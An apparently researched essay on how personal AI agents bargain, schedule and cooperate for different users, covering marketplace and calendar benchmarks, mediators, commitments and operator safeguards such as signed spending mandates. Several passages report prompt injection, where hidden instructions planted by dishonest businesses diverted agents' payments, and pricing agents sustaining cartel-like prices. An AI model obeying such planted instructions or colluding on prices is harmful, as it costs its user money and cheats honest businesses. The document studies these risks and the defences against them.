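When each agent received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the leading models still did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its other features.

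When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it can do.) Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, then accept a poor early offer.

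With every model, agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Businesses that answered first generally had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. The slower business loses a sale even when its offer is just as good, but the customer loses only when the later offer is better.

Dishonest businesses could also gain. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest business. This harms honest businesses, which lose sales, as well as customers with more easily fooled agents.

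Bansal and colleagues add up the benefits of all customers, so we can't tell from their results whether a few people bore most of the losses. In their formula, one customer's purchase also doesn't reduce what another can gain. The simulation is therefore more useful for studying conflicts between customers and businesses than conflicts between two users who want the same table.

### Five agents and five meetings

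Shared calendars create more direct conflicts between users, because someone may have to move an errand so that others can meet. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, measure who bears that cost and what each agent reveals along the way. Five agents each manage one user's private calendar, which has 16 time slots. A slot may be free, or contain an errand that the agent can move at a cost, or a commitment that it can't move. The agents have to schedule five meetings, one at a time, with three users at each. For every meeting, they go through four steps:

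1. The agents exchange messages to find a suitable time.
2. If someone has contacted the agent of a user who isn't attending, that agent may move an earlier meeting that is in the way.
3. Each attending user's agent separately submits a time for the new meeting, along with any changes to its own user's calendar.
4. The software checks that all three chose the same time and that earlier meetings still match across calendars. If they don't, the meeting fails.

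In half of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the rest, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the errand. A program with access to all the calendars finds the schedule with the lowest possible penalty. A user's extra penalty is how much more they incur than they would under that schedule, counting only the meetings that the agents arranged.

Zou and colleagues measure fairness by calculating how much each user's burden differs from what it would be in the least burdensome schedule, then comparing that difference with the average for all five users. If Ana's burden is 3 higher than in that schedule and the other four users' burdens are unchanged, the average difference is 0.6. Ana's agent therefore scores 2.4, and the others score 0.6 each. Lower scores mean the users share the extra burden more evenly.

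This measure treats the schedule with the least total inconvenience as fair, which it may not be. If that schedule makes Ana move three errands and nobody else move any, agents that follow it exactly all get a perfect score of zero. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a user who bears too much of the inconvenience and one who bears too little.

The privacy measure is about what other agents learn from the conversation. At first, an observing agent has no idea whether a user is busy in a given slot, so its belief is 0.5. The leakage to that agent is

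Σ |belief − 0.5|

added up over all the slots in the user's calendar. If Ben's agent becomes 90% sure that Ana is busy on Thursday at three, that slot adds 0.4.

Nobody can observe a language model's beliefs directly, so Zou and colleagues measured leakage by asking the agents after each meeting how their beliefs about every slot had changed. They counted only changes towards the truth and subtracted an allowance for the information that scheduling requires. Before that subtraction, leakage was more than twice as high when another model estimated it from the messages. Zou and colleagues therefore treat their own figures as a lower bound.

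These are the results when errands had different costs:

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Extra cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
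| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but had the worst scores for extra cost and fairness. It proposed times and reported its user's availability about as often as other models did, but only 6.3% of its messages mentioned its own user's costs or constraints, compared with 29.2% for the others. Under their instructions, agents could not share exact costs but could say that a time was difficult.

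Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 Mini's silence left the other agents without the information they needed to share the burden fairly. If Ana's agent doesn't mention that Thursday would be difficult, the others have no reason to avoid Thursday. The model's own user probably lost the most, with an extra cost more than twice that of any other model's user. The model's results were ordinary when every errand cost the same, which fits this explanation because it then had less to disclose.

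Silence doesn't always have this effect. Llama 4 Maverick leaked less than GPT-5.4 Mini and had the best scores for extra cost and fairness. Among the six models other than GPT-5.4 Mini, those that leaked more generally shared the burden less evenly. What an agent reveals seems to matter more than how much it reveals. Mentioning one costly errand can help the group more than giving a long list of free times.

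Llama 4 Maverick's scores may make it look better than it is, though, because it was involved in many failed meetings, which don't count towards the extra cost. When its users got all their meetings, they bore some avoidable cost in 42% of cases, the same share as GPT-5.4 Mini's users, although the average amount was much smaller.

Simple scheduling programs can do much worse when they reveal almost nothing about their users. When errands had different costs, a program that sent all of a user's costs to the meeting's organiser scheduled every meeting, with an average extra cost of 0.32. A program that offered very few times, to protect privacy, scheduled 49% of meetings and had an extra cost of 2.08.

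The agent that spoke first about a meeting also leaked about a quarter more information than those that followed, but didn't get its user a better time. In an earlier set of 504 games, a keyword search suggested that almost a fifth of messages passed on what an agent knew about someone else's availability. Some of this may have been necessary to arrange the meetings. Only 35 of nearly 37,000 messages appeared to reveal a personal detail, such as a medical appointment. Users therefore had much less control over who learned when they were busy than over who learned the reason.

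### Could anyone have done better by changing?

Most of these studies observe what agents do but don't test whether any agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs, so they can't show whether the agents have reached an equilibrium.

The studies do offer some evidence about a different choice, which agent to use. According to Anthropic's estimates, either side of a Project Deal sale could get a better price by switching from Haiku to Opus. But if both sides switched, the price would be only 23 cents higher than with two Haiku agents. Suppose Opus cost each user an extra $1 per deal. Each would gain by paying for it, whatever the other did, but both would be worse off than if both had kept Haiku.

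This example leaves out the two extra deals that each Opus user made. Those deals might have created new benefits, or Opus agents might just have won them from Haiku agents. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. So there is no sign that giving everyone a better agent increases trade, but four markets are too few to settle the question.

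Liang and Xu come closer to an equilibrium test when they vary the patience figure on one side and keep the other side's fixed. For a user whose true figure is 0.9, sellers did best on average by stating it truthfully with all nine models, but buyers did better with five of the nine by claiming to be less patient than they were. Telling the truth wouldn't be an equilibrium for those buyers. The gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three figures after seeing the results. They also didn't let the other side change its figure in response.

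Their comparison with the rational benchmark can't replace such a test. An agent that bargains for three rounds isn't following the equilibrium strategy, but that strategy might serve its user badly against an opponent that doesn't follow it either.

The behaviour observed in *Magentic Marketplace* probably wouldn't last. If customers' agents take the first offer, a restaurant can gain by replying faster, even if its food and prices stay the same. Bansal and colleagues expect a race for speed, but the businesses in their simulation couldn't learn from earlier sales. *CalBench* assumes agents report truthfully, so it doesn't test whether Ana's agent could gain by exaggerating how inconvenient it would be to move her errands. Ana would have much the same incentive as a user who overstates how many computing hours they need.

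In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) directly test how a pricing agent responds when its rival cuts its price. They copy a running market in which two agents set prices for competing firms, then force one agent in the copy to cut its price once, for example from 1.81 to 1.63. Both versions use the same random numbers, so differences between them come almost entirely from the cut. If the rival lowers its own price enough in response, the cut is unprofitable.

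They used this test on small models that had learned to keep prices high, one by training against a rival that copied its prices and another by training against a rival that undercut it. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned almost as much as a cartel would. But the model trained against the copying rival didn't react to a price cut, so either agent in that pair could have gained by undercutting the other. The model trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, and in four of nine training runs a 10% cut lost money. Even then, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, so those agents hadn't quite reached an equilibrium either.

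Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished these two pairs. Researchers could study personal agents the same way, for instance by copying a set of *CalBench* calendars and making one agent exaggerate its user's costs.

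## Which commitments between agents make cooperation stable?

An agent that could gain by exaggerating or undercutting has a reason to do so, even if everyone loses when all the agents do it. Agents can avoid this by making binding commitments in advance about how they will act. This cooperation is stable only if every user gets at least what they could have secured alone. Even then, agents can fail to cooperate if they disagree about who should give way.

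### Why advice isn't enough

In this version of Sourbut and colleagues' example of two self-driving cars, each passenger has the same payoffs as their car. Car 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car 2 takes the Autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The Autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, the passengers would get a total of 8 instead of 6. Tossing a fair coin for the Autobahn would therefore give each passenger 4 on average.

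Suppose a navigation service tosses the coin and recommends a road to each car. The car sent to the beachfront gets 2 if it obeys but 3 if it joins the other car on the Autobahn, so it disobeys, and both passengers get 3 again.

A set of recommendations that every agent wants to follow is called a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. A coordinator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own part. Let *p* be the probability of each combination and *uᵢ* agent *i*'s payoff. For every action *aᵢ* that the coordinator might recommend, and every alternative *bᵢ*, a correlated equilibrium requires

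Σ *p*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*)] ≥ 0

The sum covers everything the other agents might have been told. The condition means that an agent that has heard its recommendation, and expects the others to follow theirs, can't gain by doing something else. Any scheme that ever sends one of the cars to the beachfront violates this condition.

Recommendations work better when the agents' main problem is to make matching choices. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives the example of two negotiating agents that must use the same message format. Free-form language is worth 5 to one user and 3 to the other, a structured format is worth 3 and 5, and a mismatch costs each user 2. Settling on either format is an equilibrium, but it favours one user. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, but the formats often clash and each user averages only 0.92. If a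 coordinator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both agents, each user averages 4. Neither agent disobeys, because that would turn its user's payoff of 5 or 3 into a loss of 2.

The clinic's website is more like the two cars, so Ana's agent would ignore any advice to check patiently.

### Handing over the decision

A mediator is a trusted program to which agents can hand over their decision, and which acts for those that do. It announces its rules in advance. For the two cars, these rules are enough:

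- If both cars delegate, the mediator tosses a coin and sends one car to each road.
- If only one car delegates, the mediator sends that car to the Autobahn.

If car 2 delegates, car 1 gets 4 on average by delegating too, 3 by driving itself to the Autobahn, and 2 by driving itself to the beachfront. Car 2 faces the same payoffs if car 1 delegates, so both cars delegating is an equilibrium.

The rule for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator also tossed a coin when only one car delegated, the other car could take the Autobahn and average 4.5, because it would have the road to itself half the time.

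Delegating also carries no risk here, since a car that delegates alone ends up on the Autobahn, where it would have gone anyway. But a car gains nothing by delegating alone, so neither car delegating is still an equilibrium, and someone has to get both to sign up.

The cars must also sign up before the coin toss and be unable to withdraw afterwards, because the loser gets only 2, less than the 3 it could have had alone. A passenger who required at least 3 couldn't accept the lottery.

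A contract can remove that risk if the passengers can pay each other. Suppose they agree that a passenger whose car is alone on the Autobahn pays 2 to the passenger on the beachfront. Each then gets 4 for certain when the cars take different roads. The beachfront passenger no longer has a reason to switch, because switching would cut their payoff from 4 to 3. Once both have signed, a recommendation is enough to settle who takes which road. However, this works only for losses that money can compensate, which might include a slower journey but perhaps not a missed medical appointment.

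### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can also cooperate without a mediator if they can inspect each other. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each user submits a program that reads the other program's code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines the programs as being in equilibrium when neither side could do better by replacing its own program after seeing the other's.

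Suppose both agents at the clinic submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, check once a minute. Otherwise, flood the site." Each user then has a 90% chance of an appointment. If Ana's agent submitted anything different, Ben's would flood the site and her chance would be 10% at most. Checking once a minute is therefore an equilibrium, even though the agents meet only once and can't retaliate later.

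Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. A program that behaved the same but had one extra space would count as different, and both agents would flood the site. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

Analysing another agent's code has been difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. Analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code, and a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. The paper's own approach is to write strategies in ordinary prose and have a language model interpret them.

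Strategies written in prose suit personal agents, whose behaviour depends on written instructions and a model's weights rather than on a short program. But a written strategy is a commitment only if something makes the agent follow it. Ben's agent could read the strategy of Ana's agent, but it would also have to verify that Ana's agent was using it.

### What agents will agree to voluntarily

Results about how much commitments can achieve are called folk theorems. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise what they have in common. Let *vᵢ* be the most that user *i*'s agent can secure whatever the others do. With suitable commitments, agents can reach any feasible result in equilibrium as long as

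*uᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ* for every user *i*

A result is feasible if some combination of actions, or a lottery over combinations, produces it. The agents commit to the result they want and to limiting any agent that breaks away to what it could have secured alone, so no agent gains by breaking away.

Each car can guarantee itself a payoff of 3 by taking the Autobahn. If a weighted coin gives car 1 the Autobahn with probability *w*, car 1 averages 2 + 4*w* and car 2 averages 6 − 4*w*. Both get at least 3 whenever *w* is between a quarter and three-quarters. A mediator could therefore sustain any average payoffs in the range from 3 for car 1 and 5 for car 2 to 5 for car 1 and 3 for car 2. The theorem doesn't determine which of these payoffs results, though a bargaining rule such as Nash's would give a fair coin.

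The theorem is much less encouraging for the computing pool. If Ben values every hour, his agent can secure five by requesting ten. Giving Ana six hours would leave him with four, so his agent would refuse to join any mediator, program or contract that gave her six. Ana can secure five hours too. The only division that gives each of them at least five is five each, which the agents reach without any commitments.

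There are a few ways around this. If Ben cares only about getting his three hours, a mediator could request six hours for Ana and four for him, and he would have no reason to refuse. If Ben values every hour but Ana can pay, she might buy the hour she lacks. For example, if finishing her job is worth £20 to her and an hour is worth £3 to Ben, a payment of £5 would leave both better off. If the pool has new hours each week, Ana could also take six this week in exchange for giving Ben six next week.

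If she has nothing that Ben wants, no voluntary scheme can give her six hours. She can get them only through an enforced entitlement, such as scheduling software that reserves six hours for her whether or not Ben's agent agrees. This lowers the hours Ben can secure from five to four, and any voluntary deals then start from that split.

An imposed rule can help the group while harming one of its members. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose models for the agents that will bargain for them, and one can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Without rules, each party gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that would have used it gets only 3.85, so it would not have volunteered for the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the general problem and suggest that a designer could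 require every intervention to be a Pareto improvement, which would rule out this ban.

### Do language models use mediators and contracts?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of supporting cooperation. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, play with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see, delegate to a mediator, or sign contracts for payments that depended on their actions. The paper proves that each can sustain any result that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The two repeated versions need a high enough chance of another round, and the version with changing partners also needs records that go back through partners' earlier partners. In the dilemmas tested, everyone refusing to cooperate remains an equilibrium under all four.

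They then tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a small version of the Traveller's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. When a game allowed mediators or contracts, every agent proposed one and the agents voted on which to use. The scores below run from 0% if nobody cooperates to 100% if everyone does. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points gradually replace those that earn fewer.

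| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-performing models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with longer records | 23% | Not measured |
| Changing partners, with short records | 32% | Not measured |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the last column, selfish agents drive out cooperative ones when there is no arrangement between them. When there is a mediator or contract, the models that cooperate under it are the most successful.

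Personal agents will often deal with strangers, so the results for changing partners matter most for them, but these results are the weakest. Longer records, which included what an agent's partners had done with their own earlier partners, slightly reduced cooperation. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record.

Contracts had the best average score, but models benefited unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning scored 114%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56% and GPT-4o 45%. A score above 100% means that a model got more than it would have from mutual cooperation, which in these games is only possible at another player's expense. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous. Contracts can therefore produce a good result for the group but a poor one for the user of a generous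 agent.

Mediators divided the benefits more evenly among the better models. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored 85% to 87%, but GPT-4o scored 24%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move, then picked a move at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

In these tests, software carried out every mediator's rules and every contract exactly as written. Agents in a real market would also have to decide whether to trust the mediator.

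### When users disagree about who would have given way

Both cars know what will happen without a deal, so both can see that a coin toss is an improvement. In other disputes, each side expects to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse such a case, based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both want the same evening at a tennis court. Each agent can insist on having first choice of times, or yield. If both insist, the club bans both users, which costs each £9. Ben's agent can also withdraw completely, leaving Ana the whole evening. Payoffs are in pounds, with Ana's first.

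| | Ben's agent insists | Ben's agent yields | Ben's agent withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Ana's agent yields** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Ben's agent never withdraws, because yielding is better for Ben whatever Ana's agent does. In the remaining game, Ana's agent insists and Ben's yields in one equilibrium, and they do the reverse in another. In a third, each insists with probability 1/6.

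If each agent expects the other to yield, each expects £5 for its user and will turn down a coin toss worth £3 on average. No other deal would satisfy both, because together they want £10 and the evening is worth at most £8. Even an agent that expected to yield would have a reason to claim it didn't.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids the argument. It is a change that leaves every user at least as well off however the original game would have turned out, and leaves someone better off in at least one case. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Sauerberg and Oesterheld produce one here with a "token game". The agents simultaneously declare whether they insist or yield, but the declarations have no direct effect. Instead, the agents have committed in advance to what they will do after each pair of declarations:

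- If Ana's agent declares "insist" and Ben's "yield", Ben's agent withdraws and Ana pays Ben £3.
- If Ana's agent declares "yield" and Ben's "insist", Ben's agent withdraws and Ana pays Ben £5.
- If both declare "yield", Ben's agent withdraws and Ana pays Ben £4.
- If both declare "insist", a lottery makes both agents really insist with probability 5/12 and really yield with probability 7/12. Nobody pays anything.

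Withdrawing is useful because it produces the largest total, £8, and the payment then makes it worthwhile for Ben. These are the average payoffs from the token game:

| | Ben's agent declares "insist" | Ben's agent declares "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent declares "insist"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Ana's agent declares "yield"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff follows the same formula:

new payoff = ½ × old payoff + 2.5

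Rescaling payoffs in this way doesn't change what an agent prefers, so the agents face the same strategic problem. In both games, for example, an agent should insist only if it thinks the chance of the other insisting is less than one in six. If they play both games the same way, the user who would have won still gets £5, and the one who would have given way gets £3 instead of £1. If both would have yielded, each gets £4 instead of £3. If both would have insisted, each loses £2 on average instead of £9. Both agents can therefore accept the token game without revealing, or even knowing, who would have won.

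The agreement has to keep some risk of a ban, as a milder version of the original disaster, because the threat of disaster made the other side give way. Suppose instead the agents agreed that each user would get £4 if both declared "insist". Insisting would then be the better declaration whatever the other agent did, so both would insist and each user would get £4. A user who expected to win £5 would reject that deal.

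Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme had users give their agents different goals. Others would then have to verify an agent's actual goals, which nobody can do reliably with a language model. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that token games are easier to enforce, because anyone can check afterwards whether the players did what they promised. A court could enforce the agreement, or the risk to their reputations could be enough to make players keep it.

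### How often do such improvements exist?

An improvement must follow a formula like the one above for each user, with some positive multiplier and some constant. If a result already gives the users the largest possible total, nobody can gain from it without someone else losing, so its payoffs must stay the same. If two such results give Ana different payoffs, her formula must leave both unchanged. The only straight-line formula that does this leaves every number unchanged, so Ana can't gain at all.

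For instance, if Ben's agent couldn't withdraw from the court, every result except the ban would already give Ana and Ben the largest total, £6. Ana would get £5, £3 or £1 and Ben would get the rest, so no token game could help either of them, even with payments.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the exact condition for an improvement to exist when users can pay each other. One exists if none of the results the agents might reach has the largest total payoff. If some do, an improvement exists only if some user gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the highest or lowest the user could get, and the user could also get a different payoff.

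Sometimes only one user gains. Suppose again that Ben's agent can't withdraw, but insisting alone is worth £6 to Ana instead of £5. The result where Ana's agent insists alone now has the largest total, £7, so its payoffs have to stay the same. Ana's £6 is her highest payoff, and her others can rise towards it, from £3 to £3.60, from £1 to £2 and from −£9 to −£6. Ben gains nothing, because his £1 from that result lies between his other payoffs, and any formula that kept it fixed and raised his higher payoffs would reduce his lowest one.

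To see how common these improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games in which each player had three to nine actions.

| Type of agreement | Games with an improvement, without payments | Games with an improvement, with payments |
|---|---|---|
| The agents commit to a single result | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| The agents play a token game | 9.0% | 46.3% |
| The users change their agents' goals | 6.4% | 12.1% |

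Most of the 46.3% consists of games in which a token game with payments could help only one of the two players. These make up 33% of all games, while it could help both players in about 13%. A user with nothing to gain has no reason to refuse or to agree, and might demand a favour in return. The games' payoffs are also random, unlike those in real disputes, so these figures are better for comparing types of agreement than for predicting how often users could benefit.

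An outsider can make an improvement possible when the two users can't achieve one alone. In the court example without the option to withdraw, Ana and Ben could sell someone a contract that pays the buyer £24 if both agents declare "insist". If both did, the agents would actually choose a result worth £6 in total and the users would pay out £24, leaving each with the same £9 loss as before. But the money would go to the buyer instead of being wasted on a ban. A buyer who thought each agent would insist one time in six would value the contract at 67p, which Ana and Ben could split in advance. This works only if the buyer can't influence the agents and the agents don't change their play because of the price. It would be a lot of trouble for a dispute over a tennis court, but it could make sense for larger disputes.

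### Do agents play equivalent games alike?

The word "safe" depends on two assumptions. One is that agents never choose an action that is worse for them than some other action whatever the others do, so removing it doesn't change how they play. The other is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call these assumptions plausible in many settings. They would rather rely on them than predict which equilibrium agents will choose, a problem they consider "probably unsolvable". But their case is theoretical and isn't evidence of how language models behave.

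The first assumption looks reasonable for recent models in simple games, but not for every model a user might have. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play games without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always avoided moves that were worse for them whatever the other players did. But GPT-4o made the cooperative move about half the time in most of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where that move is always worse for the player who makes it.

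The second assumption is more doubtful. An agent that calculates its best response would treat the two court games alike. A language model might instead react to the size of the worst loss, and insist more readily when it stands to lose £2 rather than £9. Suppose both agents would have yielded in the original game, for £3 each, but both declare "insist" in the token game. Each user then loses £2 on average, so the supposedly safe agreement has made each £5 worse off.

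Language models respond to more than the logic of a game. Tewolde and colleagues' arrangements can all support full cooperation in theory, but the models' average scores under them ranged from 23% to 80%. Those games weren't strictly equivalent, so the result is a reason for caution but not a proper test. A developer could run one cheaply by having the same models play both court games many times and comparing how often they insist.

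### Commitments that clash

The ability to commit can also make disputes worse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Suppose they act for Ana and Ben. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
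| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each agent submits a program that can read the other's. Ana's agent thinks Ben's program will probably demand slot 2 but give way to a program that always chooses slot 1, so it submits one that does. Ben's agent reasons in the same way and submits a program that always chooses slot 2. Both agents made the best choice given their beliefs, but the users don't meet.

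The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, describes a similar danger when agents take time to verify each other's commitments. Two AI systems dividing something could each commit to demanding 60% of it before either sees that the other has done the same. An agent could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. Each therefore has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

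DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each program keeps its original demand but adds a clause that applies only if the other program can renegotiate too. If the demands clash and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Ana's and Ben's agents could agree to fall back on slot 3 this way.

The agents may then disagree about which improvement to adopt, which looks like the original dispute again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of results it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the two programs choose from the results in both sets. Under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to accept enough results to guarantee every user at least the lowest payoff they would get in any Pareto-optimal result. For both Ana and Ben, this payoff is 1, the same as if their agent had given in completely.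 Ana's agent can safely offer Ben this much, because he gains nothing by forcing a clash if he ends up no better off than if he had given in.

They also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Compared with slot 3, slot 1 would be better for Ana and no worse for Ben, and slot 2 would be better for Ben and no worse for Ana. But the agents may never agree on whether to choose slot 1 or slot 2.

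The assumptions are demanding. Each agent must be able to check the other's program precisely, including how it would have responded to different programs. Each must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists further open questions, such as what happens if one agent commits first. Its informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements.

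Making clashes less harmful may also encourage bigger demands, much as insurance can make people less careful. Suppose the calendar software booked slot 3 after every clash. If Ana's agent demanded slot 1, she would get 3 if Ben's agent gave way and 1 if it didn't. If her agent gave way, she would never get more than 1. Neither agent would have a reason to give way, so the users would meet in slot 3 every time and get 1 each, although either of the other slots would give one of them 3 without leaving the other worse off.

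The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent should agree to a fallback only if the other side demands no more than it would have without one. This is hard to check, because Ana's agent would need to know what Ben's would have demanded if a clash had meant no meeting.

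## What can the operator of a shared deployment build in?

The operator of a shared deployment, such as the team that runs the computing pool, controls software that every agent has to use. It can therefore run a mediator itself, or reserve six hours for Ana whether or not Ben's agent agrees. It can also check what agents spend, restrict what they disclose, or replace them with one coordinator for everybody. The operator has little control over other protections, because they depend on how companies train their agents and what the law requires of those companies.

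### Spending limits that an agent can't change

A mandate is a record, checkable by machine, of what a user has authorised an agent to do. It guards against an agent that misreads an instruction, forgets it or obeys a stranger's. Suppose Ana wants a hotel room in Lyon for the night of 12 March and will pay no more than £200. A signed mandate for this purchase could work as follows:

1. Ana's phone shows her the terms: one room in Lyon, the night of 12 March, at most £200 including taxes, one purchase only, valid until Friday. It also shows which agent may use the mandate.
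2. When she approves, the phone signs the record with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the phone. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that she approved these exact terms, because changing a single digit would make the signature invalid.
3. Her agent finds a room for £180 and sends the mandate with the order. It signs the order with its own key, to prove that it is the agent the mandate names.
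4. The payment software checks both signatures, the expiry date, and whether Ana has cancelled the mandate or the agent has already used it. It pays only if the place and date match and the total is £200 or less.

If a hidden instruction on a website causes the agent to try to book a £400 suite, the payment fails. The agent can't raise the limit because it doesn't have Ana's key. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which is built around signed mandates.

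Without a mandate, a hotel can't tell what Ana has allowed. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared with it, so a business sees only the user. They want businesses to be able to check who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what the agent may do.

SharedOS, open-source software for agents that act for different people, uses similar records for access to data. Each record lists who gives the permission, who receives it, which data and actions it covers, its purpose, and when it expires. The software has to check each request against a single complete permission, not a combination of parts from several. Suppose Ana lets Ben's agent read her calendar and lets her sister's agent edit her shopping list. Software that combined the two permissions could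 let Ben's agent edit her calendar. SharedOS's *Threat model* also rules out permissions created by agents' messages, so Ben's agent couldn't get access by writing that Ana had agreed. SharedOS is still a prerelease, and its *Release readiness* page warns against treating it as a security barrier for live systems.

A price cap suits this kind of enforcement because a program can compare two numbers and always get the same answer. Ana might also want her agent to be friendly to the hotel's staff, but an order has no field for friendliness, so checking for it means reading and judging the messages. A second language model could do this, but it might misjudge a joke or itself follow an instruction hidden in them.

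Some rules need both an exact check in code and a judgement by a language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a system called FORGE to a personal agent that talks to its user's family, manager and colleagues. With one shared memory, health details from a private chat could come up when the manager asks about scheduling. The designers therefore split the agent into four, each with its own memory, and let them communicate through a single tool. When another agent queries the personal one, code checks which agent is asking and which is answering. A language model then decides whether the reply gives a reason for the user's absence.

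This is close to what Ana needs to keep the reason for her busy Thursday private. The exact check will always detect that a request comes from her manager's side, but the model might still approve "she can't eat before noon that day", which gives no reason but strongly suggests one.

A mandate can stop Ana's agent from overspending, but it can't guarantee a minimum, such as her six computing hours. That requires a reservation in the pool's scheduling software.

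### When a correct refusal hurts the user

Strict checks can leave a user worse off than if the agent had never started. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to rent an apartment. The task crosses a boundary between companies, where a security monitor detects a violation and correctly stops the work. The user loses the deposit, although the security system has succeeded by the usual standards.

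The paper's remedy is to include a way of undoing each step in the permission for that step. Permission to pay a deposit would then include the procedure for getting it back if the rental fell through. That seems sensible, but the landlord would have to accept those terms before taking the money.

An operator should also tell the agent its limits in advance. Dube's auction experiments showed that honest users can lose money when software cuts a bid after the agent has chosen it.

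### Rules about what agents may disclose

Agents can leak information even when nobody is trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer support and office work, without any attackers. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

The operator can build in privacy policies for specific categories of information. *How Should Your Agent Talk to Mine?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used SharedOS to study exchanges between agents of different owners. It covered six models from three providers and measured both how useful the agents were to each other and how well they protected their owners' data. Only category-specific policies improved the balance between the two, while general instructions to be careful with private information had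 no statistically detectable effect.

A policy of this kind might let Ana's agent share meeting times and project deadlines but not salaries, bank balances or medical details. The agent then has to recognise which category a question belongs to, which is easier than working out what Ana would consider private. Some questions will still be hard to categorise. A hiring budget, for example, is a project detail but may reveal what a new colleague earns.

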